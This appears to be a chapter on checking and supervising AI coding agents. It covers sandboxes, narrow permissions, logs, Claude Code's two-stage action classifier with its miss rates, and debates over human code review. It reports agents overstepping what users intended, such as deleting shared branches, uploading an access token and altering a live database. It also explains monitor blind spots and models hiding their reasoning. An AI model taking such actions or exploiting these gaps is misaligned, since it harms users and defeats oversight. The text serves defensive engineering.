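Before any scored test, a check that takes less work can reject artefacts that don't run. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that first confirms that each generated agent starts and has the required inputs and outputs. A model then simulates the agent on sample inputs and compares the simulated outputs with the agent's specification. If the agent fails, the system repairs only the stage that caused the fault. A simulation is weaker evidence than a real run, because the model may make the same mistake that produced the fault.

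A new version can also raise the average score while breaking something that worked. Self-Harness, in which a model edits its own harness, guards against this by rejecting any edit that lowers the score on either of two sets of tasks. But it compares totals, so an edit that fixes three tasks and breaks three others in one set can still pass if the other set improves. Scores also vary by chance. An edit with no real effect has roughly a one in four chance of being accepted, because each set's score is about as likely to go up as down. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the evaluation and adding up the results.

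A stricter rule requires every task that worked before to work again. This suits ordinary code, which usually gives the same result each time, but it is too strict for agents. Suppose the current skill labels each of 50 old failures correctly 95% of the time. All 50 labels will be right in only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of trials, so the rule would have a 92% chance of rejecting a new version that is exactly as good. If the engineer runs each failure three times and requires two correct labels, the chance of rejection falls to about 30%. She could also keep the strict rule for a few bugs that the team must not miss, and run those many times.

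Stricter rules for accepting rewrites don't necessarily produce better artefacts. Hu and Tang tried two rules that required more evidence before a rewrite was accepted, and the final instructions were about 2 points less accurate than with the simple rule of keeping any rewrite that scored higher. The difference could be due to chance. Strict rules are therefore mainly useful for protecting what already works.

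Teams need to be able to restore an earlier version when a bad one gets through. They can keep skills, context files and workflow scripts in the code repository, which stores earlier versions along with the author and date of each change. The reason for each change is also worth saving. For every edit it evaluates, Self-Harness records which parts of the harness changed, what the edit was for, how it scored and whether the system accepted it. Tool connections and schedules are often stored outside the repository, so someone has to save copies separately.

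Restoring an earlier version of a skill doesn't undo what agents did with the newer one. If agents using the faulty version closed 40 tickets, somebody still has to find and reopen them.

### Limiting the damage

Some faults will pass every test, so a team also has to limit what a faulty artefact can do. The harness or operating system has to enforce that limit, because an agent may touch live data even when told not to, as the Replit accident showed.

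An *isolated environment*, or sandbox, gives an agent a copy of the files it needs and blocks access to everything else. Fu and colleagues list sandboxes and permission boundaries among the standard parts of a harness. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that any task requiring wider network access breaks the isolation. This helps explain why people turn sandboxes off.

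Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do outside the sandbox. Anthropic keeps an internal record of cases where agents took more initiative than the user intended. A simple limit would probably have prevented each of these three:

| What the agent did | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|
| Deleted branches on a shared server after misreading a request | An access key that can't delete branches there |
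| Uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster | An environment that doesn't contain the token |
| Tried to change the structure of a live database | An access key for a test copy only |

The nightly job needs to read logs and report the results. Its key for the test server can be read-only, and its key for the issue tracker can let it comment on tickets but not close them. Logs may contain passwords or customers' details, so the job should be able to send data only to those two services.

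Replacing permanent actions with ones people can undo also helps. An agent that repairs bugs can put each repair on a separate branch, and a cleanup tool can move files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. Backups help only if someone has tried restoring from them. Nobody can undo leaking a password or emailing customers, so those are the actions to forbid or have a person approve first.

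Finally, a log lets people trace a fault. It should record the commands an agent ran and the versions of the model, skills and context file the agent used, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. An investigator could then trace the faulty payments repair to the false remark in the context file.

### How a model reviews another agent's actions

Some risky actions are necessary for the job, but asking a person to approve each one is weak protection. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of the 1,053 testers stopped a dangerous command. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide instead.

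Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately allows those that only read or search and those that the user's rules permit. It also allows edits to files in the project, because people can review and undo them through version control. A context file such as AGENTS.md is usually in the project too, so somebody still has to review changes to it. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and subagent launches.

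The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. But if an agent cancels "job 123" and the user never mentioned that number, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

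The review has two stages. The first is a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the model considers the same information again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic gives these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions, wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
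| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool usable by removing most false alarms, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's permission.

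A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. In non-interactive mode, no user is there to answer, so it ends the run. The nightly job could therefore stop before it finishes, and the engineer needs an alert when the list is missing. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 ordinary actions on average, so a very long run may end when nothing is wrong.

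The classifier also checks handovers between agents. A subagent treats the lead agent's prompt as a request from the user, so before the handover the classifier checks whether the user wanted that task. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

### Reading where a mistake would cost most

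These limits and automatic checks leave people with less to read, but the volume of code is still growing. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over about a year at Meta, the amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code to review. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review.

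Morris (2026), in *Taking Agentic Engineering End to End*, suggests deciding how much proof a program needs by asking who uses it and what happens if it goes wrong. A fault may annoy its author or cause a catastrophe for customers. The expected saving from each minute of reading can be written as

p · r · L / t,

where p is the chance of a fault, r is the chance that the reader finds it, L is the loss it would cause and t is the reading time. Suppose a reader finds 40% of faults, about the rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The other numbers here are invented.

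| What the engineer could read | Chance of a fault | Loss | Time | Expected saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a live database | 2% | $50,000 | 20 minutes | $20 |
| The format of the morning summary | 20% | $50 | 5 minutes | $0.80 |

The summary is ten times as likely to have a fault, but the database change deserves her attention first. By the same reasoning, every change to a context file is usually worth reading, because the file is short and affects many tasks.

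The right check also depends on how people will use the output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small repair to a failing test. If a developer reads the repair before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent adds it to the program without review, the team also needs to know how bad a failure could be, how quickly anyone would notice, and whether the agent behaves consistently. The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but it explains why a check that was sufficient may stop being so after a team removes the human reviewer.

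For frequent, low-risk output, a random sample is enough to catch common errors. If the engineer checks 30 randomly chosen labels each month and all are right, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. She could still easily miss a rare but serious mistake.

### Plans and tests before code

Reviewers can also save time by looking at work earlier. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Participants rated three strategies as most useful: giving reviewers more support and resources, doing more of the checking before a change reaches them, and directing their attention to the most important concerns. These ratings are developers' opinions, and the study didn't compare the number of faults under each strategy.

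Engineers can check an agent's plan before it writes any code. If the plan is to fix a login failure by retrying until it works, an engineer can reject it in a minute rather than read 600 lines of code first. But an agent may depart from an approved plan, so she still has to check the result in some way.

She can also review the tests before the agent writes the repair. A good test for a bug fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A program can confirm both, while she checks that the test describes the behaviour she wants. The agent should not be able to change the test after her review. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) proposes having AI systems infer what each function should do and, for some programs, write a proof that a computer can check. A proof gives more assurance than tests, but only that the code meets its written specification,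 so somebody still has to judge whether the specification is right.

Automatic checks that run before human review could remove routine problems before a person starts reading. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) describes an experiment in building such a check, which began by having Claude identify a team's strongest reviewers.

### Must a person read generated work before anyone uses it?

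Some teams have stopped reading code altogether. StrongDM, a security software company, has the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test code until it meets them. Willison connects this to the "Dark Factory", the stage at which nobody looks at the code that agents produce, named after factories that need no lights because only robots work there.

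The case for this approach is partly practical. If agents write code faster than people can read it, compulsory review either delays the work or becomes cursory. Experiments also show that even review that looks careful misses many faults. A team might find more by spending the same hours on better scenarios, which it can reuse for every later version.

Other approaches keep people in charge of the process without having them read every change. In what Morris calls "humans on the loop", people design the instructions and checks that guide agents, and improve them when something goes wrong. Böckeler argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and Ray, 2026) similarly proposes that developers inspect selected evidence about an agent's work, together with its justification, instead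 of the raw output.

OpenAI's team, whose agents do almost all the reviewing, works largely this way, and Anthropic has moved in the same direction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code and that, according to the team, nobody has a complete picture of the program. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

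Others object that a team can't be responsible for software nobody on it understands. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. There are also practical reasons for someone to understand the code. Roychoudhury and colleagues point out that people trust a colleague's code partly because they can ask that colleague questions. Someone who has read the code can also repair it when the agents are stuck, and may notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

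Programmers already rely on software they have never read, such as compilers and libraries. This only partly justifies leaving an agent's code unread, because millions of people use a popular compiler and its faults tend to come to light, whereas a workflow script that an agent wrote last night may have one user. V and colleagues add that when agents build on one another's work, the final program depends on earlier outputs that perhaps nobody has examined.

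One option is to have AI review the code, and many organisations already do. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. In Murphy-Hill's survey, people who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes. This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because the teams with the most changes may be the most likely to adopt it.

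The more serious worry is that an AI reviewer may share the author's mistakes. Suppose 10% of changes contain a fault, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of faults. One reviewer leaves faults in 2% of changes, and two leave them in 0.4%. But suppose half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the author and every reviewer share. One reviewer then leaves faults in 6% of changes, two leave them in 5.2%, and more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 5%. The shared proportion is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. In the translation of Bun, two AI reviewers checked every file and 19 regressions still got through.

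A different kind of check should therefore help more than another copy of the same reviewer. For the nightly job, comparing the list with the test server's count would catch missing failures even if every model had overlooked them. Teams of agents also benefited more from making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety than from reviewing each part.

Supervising the process also depends on seeing what agents are doing, which is becoming harder. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Auto mode's classifier never reads the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't lose information this way. But a reviewer that sees only actions can miss a harmful purpose behind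 ordinary-looking steps. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

This weakens the case for leaving everything to automatic reviewers, but compulsory reading still works poorly, because people who skim thousands of lines understand little of them. It makes more sense to require a person to understand the work where a failure could stay hidden or do lasting damage. That includes repairs to the payments code and much of the security software that StrongDM makes, where a weakness can pass every scenario and go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. It doesn't include the labels from the nightly job, because the engineer can correct a wrong one the next morning.
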